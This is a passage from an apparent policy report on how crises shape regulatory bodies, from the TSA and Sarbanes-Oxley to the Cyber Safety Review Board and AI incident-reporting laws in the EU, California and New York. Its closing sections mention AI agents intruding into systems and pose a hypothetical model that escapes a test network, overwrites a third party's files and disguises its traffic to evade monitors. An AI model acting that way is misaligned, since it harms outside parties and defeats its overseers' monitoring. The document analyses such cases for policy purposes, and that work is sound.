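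Mueller and Stewart borrow an explanation from the journalist James Fallows. If a politician supports more security and no attack follows, the security seems to have worked, and if an attack does follow, the country seems to need more security. A politician who cuts security gets no credit for years without an attack and all the blame if one happens. The airlines also had little reason to want to take screening back.

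This pressure doesn't determine how much a government spends, though. Britain faced a greater threat from home-grown terrorism, yet it spent proportionally less than half as much as the United States, and its politicians don't seem to have suffered for it. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bomb killed 241 of them in 1983, and he won re-election the next year.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the auditors' regulator

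Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. The House of Representatives passed a modest bill the following April, and a stronger one moved slowly through the Senate until late June, when the telephone company WorldCom admitted to an enormous accounting fraud. Five weeks later President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Only three members of Congress voted against the final version.

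The law professor Roberta Romano wrote the best-known attack on the act, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), which examined four of the act's rules. Two required companies to have audit committees made up of independent directors and to have their chief executives certify the accounts. The other two barred companies from buying most kinds of consulting from their own auditors and from lending money to their executives.

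Romano charges that Congress revived old proposals. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had pursued the idea again in 1999 and 2000. Reformers then presented these proposals as the remedy for what went wrong at Enron, although some had little to do with its collapse. The provision on loans began as a duty to disclose them, and the Senate turned it into a ban by adopting an amendment without debate. Romano found that existing research suggested the four rules would do investors little good, and that legislators ignored this research or had never heard of it.

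This is an example of Kingdon's policy window, and Romano cites Kingdon. The share of Americans with a lot of confidence in big business had fallen from 28 to 20 per cent in a year. Normally, companies and accountants would have fought the bill and exposed its weak points, but the scandals had discredited them. The shock that made the law possible therefore also silenced the people best placed to criticise the draft, even if their motive would have been self-interest.

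J. Robert Brown, another law professor, replied to the critics in *Criticizing the Critics* (2006). He conceded that the law was unevenly drafted and that Congress had not vetted it in the usual way, but thought it had improved how companies were run. He suspected that many critics attacked it so fiercely because it contradicted their theory that competition between states already produces good company law.

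Romano's article also criticizes less of the law than its title suggests. It leaves aside the law's most important institution, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines auditors. Most of the later complaints concerned section 404, which makes companies pay an auditor to check their internal safeguards against error and fraud.

#### What ten years of research found

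*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies. The law's direct costs were large at first. One survey found that America's thousand biggest companies spent an average of $5.9 million each complying with section 404 in its first year. Small companies paid more in proportion to their size. The costs then fell quickly as companies and auditors gained experience.

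The benefits are harder to measure. Auditors uncovered 24 per cent of the frauds revealed after the law, up from 6 per cent before it. The share of companies where auditors reported serious weaknesses under section 404 fell from 16.9 per cent of those checked in 2005 to 2.4 per cent in 2010. But the scandals had frightened investors and directors, who might have demanded better accounts without the law. Nearly every large public company had to comply, so researchers had no similar group of exempt companies for comparison.

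Some researchers avoided this problem by comparing companies just above $75 million in market value, which had to comply with section 404, with companies just below, which did not. Critics had said that the law made executives too cautious to invest. Investment fell by a similar amount in both groups, and the decline had begun by 1999. This suggests that section 404 did not reduce investment among small companies, but the comparison can't settle the matter for large ones.

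Coates and Srinivasan concluded that nobody could say whether the law as a whole did more good than harm. They also noted that this uncertainty helps the law's opponents, because its costs are easier to see than its benefits, which are largely frauds that nobody committed. Companies were less hostile than the political debate suggested, but they were not enthusiastic. In an SEC survey around the end of 2008, 19 per cent thought section 404 brought a net benefit and another 20 per cent thought its benefits equalled its costs.

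#### How officials repaired a hurried law

Congress left the detailed auditing rules to the PCAOB, which could therefore correct its own mistakes. The board's first standard for section 404, in 2004, was expensive to follow and too detailed. In 2007 the board replaced it with one that let auditors concentrate on the main risks. Most companies in the SEC's survey said such changes had cut their costs by a quarter or more. The SEC kept postponing the auditors' check for the smallest companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently.

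The PCAOB's design protected it during this period. It is legally a private non-profit corporation, and it charges fees to public companies and audit firms instead of relying on Congress for annual funding. The SEC approves its budget and appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made the members hard to dismiss, but left the board otherwise intact.

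The board has passed the ten-year test but could still be abolished. In 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The provision failed because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill, which can pass by a simple majority.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Before the financial crisis of 2008, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting borrowers, and most of them gave higher priority to keeping banks sound. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a single agency for consumer finance in 2007. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor, called the act round two of "quack" corporate governance. According to Davis (2015), he was objecting to rules such as independent pay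 committees, so his criticism has little bearing on the bureau.

The bureau writes rules for mortgages, credit cards and other loans, examines large banks, and sues companies that cheat their customers. By its own count, it had won consumers about $21 billion in refunds and other relief by early 2025. That figure doesn't measure net benefit, because lenders may have responded to the cost of its rules by charging more or turning away risky borrowers.

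The bureau's designers expected the banks to keep fighting it, and gave it two main protections. The first was funding from outside the yearly budget. The director asks the Federal Reserve, the central bank, for what the bureau needs, up to a limit that Congress originally set at 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The second was a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for serious failings. One director can act faster than a divided commission, and the term was meant to outlast a change of president.

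Opponents attacked both features. In 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would confirm no director until Congress replaced the post with a commission and took control of the budget. The bureau had no confirmed director until 2013. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the president must be free to dismiss the director. Lenders also challenged the funding, which the Court upheld seven to two in 2024. In the funding case, home builders and mortgage lenders, which the bureau regulates, warned the Court that throwing out the bureau's rules could disrupt the housing market, though wanting stable rules doesn't mean they wanted a strong enforcer.

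After *Seila Law* the single director became a weakness, because a new president could take over the whole bureau by replacing one person, while a commission would have required several replacements. The funding rule stops Congress from underfunding the bureau through the yearly budget, but the director still has to request the money. Mick Mulvaney, as acting director, had already requested nothing for one quarter in 2018.

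In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the bureau's director and put Russell Vought, the White House budget chief, temporarily in charge. Vought ordered the staff to stop almost all work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the time being. In April its managers tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees. Unions and consumer groups sued, and a federal judge blocked the dismissals. An appeals panel sided with the government in August, but in December the full court set that decision aside and agreed to rehear the case.

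In July 2025 Congress cut the funding limit from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent. Senators had first proposed zero, but the parliamentarian ruled that out, as she had ruled out abolishing the PCAOB. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could not lawfully pay the bureau while the Fed was making losses. A judge rejected that argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million. When the full appeals court heard the case that February, the bureau still had its legal powers but had dropped many of its lawsuits and was doing far less than it had a little over a year earlier.

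The bureau passed the ten-year test in 2020 but ran into serious trouble in its fifteenth year. Surviving ten years evidently doesn't rule out a later collapse, particularly for a body that mainly benefits millions of borrowers who each gain a little and rarely organise.

### Whether slower laws are better

Congress created the TSA within ten weeks of the September 11 attacks and passed Sarbanes-Oxley eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. Dodd-Frank took 22 months from the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which it created, is now in worse condition than the other agencies described here. These cases count against judging a law's quality or prospects by how quickly it passed. But three shocks are too few to establish a rule about speed, and the bureau's troubles don't show that its design was bad for consumers.

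Officials' ability to change the rules afterwards seems to have mattered more. The PCAOB could rewrite an expensive standard, and did so after three years. Homeland security officials had little reason to find out which measures were failing, so weak ones could continue indefinitely.

Romano wanted a stronger safeguard: laws passed in an emergency would expire or face a formal review after a few years. That would suit AI, where the evidence changes quickly. But an expiry date would let opponents end a law just by blocking its renewal, at a time when the public has probably lost interest. A compulsory review with published evidence would avoid most of that danger if the law stayed in force unless Congress voted to change it, though this would also make a bad law harder to remove.

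## Incidents that faded and a review board that was dissolved, 2014 to 2025

The attacks of 2001 and the scandals and crises that followed led to new, though contested, agencies. Several computer security failures after 2014 did far more harm than the Morris worm but led to almost no new agencies. The US government eventually set up a board to investigate such failures, but the board lasted less than three years.

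### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

In April 2014, researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw became known as Heartbleed because it was in a feature called a heartbeat, which let a computer check that its connection to a website was still open by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request also included the message's length, but OpenSSL didn't check that the length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and receive the word plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private encryption key.

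About half a million websites were vulnerable. An attack usually left no trace, so nobody knows how much attackers stole. In one of the few confirmed thefts, Canada's tax agency lost the social insurance numbers of about 900 people.

The cause was very clear. A programmer had left out one check, and hardly anyone was paid to look for such mistakes. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Nobody had a detailed plan ready, but the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, was willing to host a fund, much as Carnegie Mellon's software institute had hosted CERT/CC. Within three weeks it persuaded about a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to pledge $100,000 a year each for at least three years. Their own products relied on free software, so they had a reason to pay. The fund had no legal basis beyond those pledges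 and no power over anyone, and nobody opposed it.

The fund paid for more OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. But it could support only a few of the thousands of free programs that companies rely on, and in December 2021 a worse flaw turned up in another one, Log4j, which programs written in Java use to keep records of what they do. A feature that its developers added in 2013 made Log4j treat certain text in a record as an instruction to fetch code from another computer, which the program could then run. An attacker only had to get a program to record the right line of text, for example by typing it into the chat in the game Minecraft.

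Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, was a different programming mistake from Heartbleed, but a few volunteers maintained the software in both cases. Log4j's volunteers had accepted a risky feature without a proper security review. The flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices, but there were fewer destructive attacks than experts had feared. The main confirmed harm was the time spent on repairs, including 33,000 hours at one US cabinet department.

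This time a proposal was ready within months. In 2020 the Linux Foundation had replaced its fund with a larger successor, which in May 2022 published a plan to spend about $150 million over two years. Companies initially pledged $30 million. They all benefited from safer free software, but each could leave the others to pay for it. A Senate bill would have given the work a legal basis by requiring CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to assess the risks of free software. The bill met little organised opposition, but Congress never passed it.

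### Equifax

Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, collects records of people's debts and sells them to lenders. In March 2017 the developers of Struts, a free program, fixed a serious flaw, and the government's response team, US-CERT, warned companies about it. Equifax's security staff told colleagues to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on a website where consumers disputed errors in their records. Hackers entered through that website in May and by the end of July had taken the names, birth dates and social security numbers of about 147 million people, nearly half the US population. Most of these people had never chosen to deal with Equifax, because lenders had supplied their records.

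Equifax's chief executive resigned in September and testified at four congressional hearings in one week. Congress had already been considering proposals for national data security rules since 2005, when criminals posing as customers bought records from the data broker ChoicePoint. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner added another in January 2018, with automatic fines that would have cost Equifax at least $1.5 billion. Congress passed none of the bills that would have set a general standard.

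The harm was enormous in total but hard for any one victim to feel. The stolen records never appeared for sale, and in 2020 prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers with the theft, which suggests that the motive was espionage. The dispute over a federal law was also older than the breach. Many companies would accept one only if it replaced stricter state laws, which consumer groups and state attorneys general insisted on keeping. The two sides also disagreed about whether victims should be able to sue. Both could tolerate having no federal law, so neither had to compromise when the hearings ended.

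Attention then faded much as the issue-attention cycle predicts, but the breach had some lasting effects. In May 2018 Congress made credit bureaus let people block access to their records for free, as part of a law that loosened rules for banks. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal agencies and the states. The settlement offered up to $125 to people who preferred cash to free credit monitoring, but it set aside only $31 million for those payments, enough to pay about 250,000 people in full. So many people applied that most could expect far less than $125.

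Studies of famous laws leave out cases like the Equifax breach. The breach had a clear cause and more victims than Enron, the company was discredited, and reform proposals already existed. Similar conditions helped pass Sarbanes-Oxley, so they can't be enough to produce a law. One difference is that WorldCom collapsed while the Senate was still considering Sarbanes-Oxley, whereas no second shock of that size followed Equifax to help pass a data security bill.

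### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software that companies and governments used to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers received the update. The hackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers, used the update and other methods to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

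Researchers had been proposing an NTSB for computer failures for decades. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create one, in an executive order on cybersecurity. The White House's *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) says the board was needed because organisations too often repeat past mistakes. The president or the secretary of homeland security could convene the board at any time. It would also meet after any incident serious enough for the government to form a special coordinating group of agencies. Security Boulevard's *The Establishment of a Cyber Safety Review Board* (2021) quotes the order's instruction that the board first review the SolarWinds attack and make recommendations within 90 days of being established.

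The department did not announce the board until February 2022, and the Associated Press's *Homeland Security creates new cyber safety board to review hacks* notes that even some supporters criticised the delay. The board then reviewed Log4j instead of SolarWinds, which officials thought others had already studied closely. It never published a review of the attack that had led to its creation, although some later accounts say it did.

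#### Who sat on it

The board had 15 members from government and business. The order reserved seats for the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the FBI and other agencies. According to SC Media, the first members also included Katie Moussouris, who ran Luta Security, and Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, a large seller of security products. Rob Joyce, who later compared the Hugging Face break-in to the Morris worm, held the NSA's seat. Heather Adkins of Google was the deputy chair.

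The members kept their other jobs. This gave the board expertise that the government would have struggled to hire, but it also meant members might have to judge their employers' competitors, customers or suppliers. Company staff on the cyber board helped write its conclusions, which companies assisting the NTSB do not do. The main safeguard was that members with a conflict of interest stepped aside, as Adkins did when the board examined Microsoft, one of Google's main rivals.

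The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. In 2023, the department asked Congress to establish the board by statute and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not act.

#### What it found

In its July 2022 report on Log4j, the board concluded that vulnerable copies of the software would probably remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found that nobody could reliably say how often attackers had exploited the flaw, partly because few organisations had to report attacks.

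The second report, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, several of them teenagers, who had broken into companies such as Nvidia, Okta and Uber. They often succeeded with simple methods, such as bribing employees or persuading a phone company to transfer a victim's number to a hacker's phone, which then received the victim's login codes. The board urged companies to stop relying on codes sent by text message, and regulators to make phone companies check such transfers more carefully. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules on transfers that November, but it had proposed them two years earlier, so the report was only part of the reason for them.

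The third report was a much harder test of the board. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge proof that they were legitimate users. They read the email of more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. In its April 2024 report, quoted by SecurityWeek, the board wrote that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "requires an overhaul".

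Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, but later admitted to the board that it had no evidence for that explanation. It corrected its public account four months later, after repeated questions from the board. A month after the report appeared, Microsoft announced that it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security.

A board without legal powers had therefore got an embarrassing admission from Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies. But Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the federal government and had strong reasons to cooperate. A company with less to lose could have refused. Even with Microsoft's help, the board never learned how the hackers got the key.

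#### How it ended

The board's next subject was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies. The hackers had entered at least nine networks, including AT&T's and Verizon's, and reached systems that carry out court-approved wiretaps. They stole recordings of calls between senior officials.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting head of homeland security ended "all current memberships on advisory committees" in the department. The memo, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), cited the department's commitment to eliminating "the misuse of resources" and told members they were welcome to reapply. It did not single out the cyber board, so there is no need to assume it was meant to punish members for a finding or stop this inquiry. The memo left the board without members but did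 not revoke the 2021 order.

The Salt Typhoon review was at an early stage. A dismissed member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate. Moussouris, who had left the previous spring, expected any new members to start from scratch.

A nominee for the department's second-highest post told senators in February that the department would re-establish the board "at the right time". In May four Democratic senators, including Warner, urged it to do so immediately. Cybersecurity Dive reported that security professionals overwhelmingly supported having the board, though some wanted it designed differently. Dmitri Alperovitch, a former member who had filled in for Adkins during the Microsoft review, called for an independent body with full-time members.

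More than a year after the dismissals, the public still had no findings on Salt Typhoon. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that dissolving the board "leaves dire lessons unlearned". That November, members of both parties proposed a new board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

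### A board that Congress kept

The Chemical Safety Board does similar work on explosions, fires and toxic leaks at industrial plants. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1989 an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23. Congress created the board in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Like the NTSB, it can only recommend changes.

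For more than seven years the board existed only in the statute because it had no funding. The Clinton administration preferred to have two existing regulators investigate chemical accidents, partly to save money. Congress eventually funded the board, and it opened in January 1998. It technically passes the ten-year test, since it had its powers and a budget in 2000, but it investigated nothing for most of that decade.

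President Trump's budgets proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board five times between 2017 and the budget for 2026, and Congress rejected every request, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025) reports that the latest request described the closure as part of a plan to "redefine the proper role of the Federal Government". The House wanted to cut the board's funding to $8.2 million, but in January 2026 both chambers agreed on $14 million, in a package that passed the House by 397 votes to 28.

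The board's defenders include the companies whose accidents it investigates. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, lobbied the White House and Congress to keep it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. The board's investigations can help a chemical company learn from an explosion at a competitor's plant. Companies may also prefer the board, which can only make recommendations, to a regulator that can fine them.

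The January money lasted only until 30 September 2026, and the president's next budget again proposed to end the board's funding. On 26 May a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The board sent a team to lead the investigation, and OPB (2026) noted that under the proposed budget the board could run out of money before the team finished.

| | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
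| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Statute | Statute | Executive order |
| Members | 5, full-time | 5, full-time | 15, part-time |
| Terms fixed by statute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on members from one party | Yes | No | No |
| Can compel testimony | Yes | Yes | No |

### Which agencies survive

Three boards are too few to show which of these differences matter. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis followed 426 federal agencies created after 1945 and found that 251 of them, or 59 per cent, had been terminated by the end of 1997. (The article gives 62 per cent, which doesn't match its own count.) Lewis did not count an agency as terminated if it had only changed its name or moved whole to another department. An agency's work often continued after it was terminated, as Peters and Hogwood had also found.

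Agencies were more likely to end once their opponents took power. An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67 per cent higher if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled if one party had controlled the presidency and Congress when the agency began and the other party now controlled both, as was the case for the cyber board in January 2025. Good performance may not protect an agency much. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, while ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created.

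A second study, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004), tested design features that limit a president's control. The fifty-year figures are projections from a statistical model, since hardly any of the agencies were that old.

- Agencies created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive fifty years than those created by executive action.
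- Agencies outside the White House's normal budget review had close to a 60 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, against 20 per cent for the others.
- A limit on how many members could come from one party more than doubled the chance.
- Fixed terms raised it from about 25 to 35 per cent, the weakest result of the four.

The NTSB has all four features. The cyber board had none, though it falls outside Lewis's data, which exclude purely advisory bodies. The data also end in 1997, and fixed terms may offer less protection now. In May 2025 the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to keep dismissed members of two independent labour boards out of office while their lawsuits continued.

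Lewis thought these features worked mainly by keeping agencies acceptable to Congress. Presidents' views vary widely while the middle of Congress shifts slowly, so an agency that presidents can't easily steer is less likely to drift away from what most legislators will tolerate. Agencies with fixed terms and party limits lasted longer, even though those features barely affect how hard an agency is to abolish. This gives Lewis's account some support over the simpler explanation that a statute is harder to undo than an order.

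As Lewis acknowledged, the study did not directly measure how strongly an agency's users supported it. An agency with powerful supporters may get both a protective design and a long life. If so, copying the design for an agency without such supporters would protect it less than these figures suggest.

Another political scientist, Eric Patashnik, makes that kind of support central to *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which follows major American reforms after they became law. The reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of interests and gave people reasons to defend the new one. After Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, airlines rebuilt their routes around hub airports and new competitors entered the market, so returning to the old rules would have been expensive for many of them. The 1986 tax reform removed special exemptions in return for lower rates, but each member of the public gained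 only a little, and the lobbyists who had won the old exemptions were still in business. Over the following years, Congress granted many new exemptions.

Some politicians plan for this. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to protect Medicare, the health insurance programme Congress created for them in 1965.

Many people admired the cyber board, but few had that kind of stake in it. Anyone could read its reports for free, and no company had built its business around them. If CERT/CC had closed in 1989, an administrator would have had nobody to call that night. By contrast, when the cyber board was dissolved, its readers lost a report they might have received a year or two later, and the telephone companies it was reviewing avoided one that might have embarrassed them.

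## AI safety institutes and reporting rules in place before July 2026

When the cyber board lost its members in January 2025, the United States and Britain each had a public institute that tested advanced AI models, and neither country had created its institute in response to an accident.

### A shock without an accident

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated it had 100 million users two months later. The release met some of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, because it was sudden and the public and politicians learned of it together. But it hurt nobody, and at first it mainly showed that AI had improved faster than most people expected. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI could pose a risk of human extinction, which gave politicians a danger to respond to.

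Britain set up an AI taskforce with £100 million in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The US government announced its own institute the same week, inside NIST, the standards agency. Both institutes tested models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and developed better ways to test. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release. But neither institute could demand access, block a release or make a company report an accident.

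The American institute was also small. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, puts the institute's fiscal 2024 budget at $10 million and compares it with Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic.

Both institutes changed their names and missions in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted it to run voluntary tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to oppose foreign rules that he considered burdensome to American companies.

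The American case is more informative about durability. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration removed all the cyber board's members the same day, yet the institute survived. It had permanent staff inside an agency that Congress had created long before, and its work on weapons and hacking suited the new administration. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also supported it, joining dozens of organisations that asked Congress in October 2024 to establish it in law. Congress did not do so that year. An advisory body can therefore survive a hostile change of government if it gives up part of its mission, but two or three years is far too short to call either institute durable.

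### Europe's duty to report serious incidents

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its draft had no specific duties for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added most of the Act's duties for these models after ChatGPT's release, over resistance from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted companies to regulate themselves. As with the American drug law of 1938, legislators added an important power to a pending bill after a shock.

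The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the company that provides such a model to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The Act counts an incident as serious only if it directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many terms in this definition vague or undefined.

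The reporting deadlines for general-purpose models come from a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published that July. The Act itself sets no number of days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It must report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that its model was involved. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and file a final version, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

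The five-day deadline starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that takes a week to recognise its own agents as the intruders, as OpenAI did in July 2026, would not miss the deadline because of that delay. This is fair to a company that is still searching its logs, but it gives the company less incentive to search quickly.

Under the code, companies don't have to report near misses separately. They only have to mention relevant patterns in reports on serious incidents, and update a model's safety report if a near miss seriously undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

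#### Whether testing counts

The code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include testing. But Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and a voluntary code can't override the Act. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a test in which an agent escapes from a simulated environment.

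Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, leaves open the wider question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. One argument for covering them is that a company can put a model into service for its own use, and one against is that the Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Much could therefore depend on what the company was testing. If the model was a version of one already on sale in Europe, the exemption for work before release would be harder to claim. The code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, which companies often use in tests.

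#### What was in force

The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In July 2026, companies were therefore legally required to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so.

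The European Commission published a template for reporting serious AI incidents in November 2025, with a statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* criticizes the template for having no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

These rules are separate from Article 73, though people sometimes confuse the two. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives its reporting deadlines as 15 days in general, ten for a death, and two for widespread infringements or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The Act's original timetable set this duty to start on 2 August 2026, so it did not apply in July either. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article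 73 (2025) does not cover general-purpose models.

### California's four kinds of incident

California was the first American state to make the largest AI developers report accidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the European threshold.

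Such a company has to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
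2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

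Summaries can make the law sound broader than it is. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* lists "loss of control or malicious misuse" as examples of what companies must report, but omits the requirement that someone be hurt.

Accidents during a company's own testing can count as incidents under the law, which has no general exemption for tests. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The only exception is in the fourth category, which excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model hid its activity from the staff running a test of its hacking skill, the company would struggle to rely on that exception, because such a test is not designed to elicit deception.

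The state may learn about lesser accidents indirectly. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company whose framework promises to report near misses would break the law by not reporting them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by one of these larger developers. The public sees little of this, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

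### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would narrow it. On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Narrowing the RAISE Act removed a potentially important reporting duty. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the original bill required companies to report an incident that demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had happened yet. The bill's examples included a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's four categories instead, so companies must report an accident in testing only if California would also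 require it.

New York still goes further than California in some ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules, including on what companies disclose after an incident. Large developers pay for the office through an annual charge, similar to the funding that protected the auditors' regulator, the PCAOB. The act sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, although DWT describes the fines as starting at $1 million.

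None of this applied in July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, if the federal government does not override it first.

### One accident under three sets of rules

Suppose that in June 2026 a large American developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on simulated targets. The company sells other models in Europe and has signed the code of practice. An engineer finds in the logs that the model got out of the test network, entered a small software firm's server and overwrote some files. Repairs will cost the firm $20,000, and nobody is hurt.

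In California, the accident falls outside the first and third categories because nobody was injured, and outside the second because the damage is far below $1 billion, which leaves only the deception category. If the model exploited a badly configured network, the company probably has nothing to report. If the model disguised its traffic to evade the company's monitors, the company has to judge whether this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it does, the company has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour rule does not apply, since nobody's life is in danger.

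In Europe, the company could argue that Article 2(8) exempts the test because the model was unreleased. If that argument failed, the company would have to decide whether the break-in was a *serious* cybersecurity breach, which the code would require it to report to the AI Office within five days. Damage of $20,000 is unlikely to be serious harm to property. But if the files contained Europeans' personal data, the break-in might breach laws that protect fundamental rights, and the company would have 15 days to report that.

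| Rules | In force in June 2026? | Must the company report? | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, but not yet enforceable | Unclear for an unreleased model | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 5 days for a serious breach, 15 for serious harm or a breach of rights |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
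| New York, RAISE Act | No | No, but the same test as California's from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

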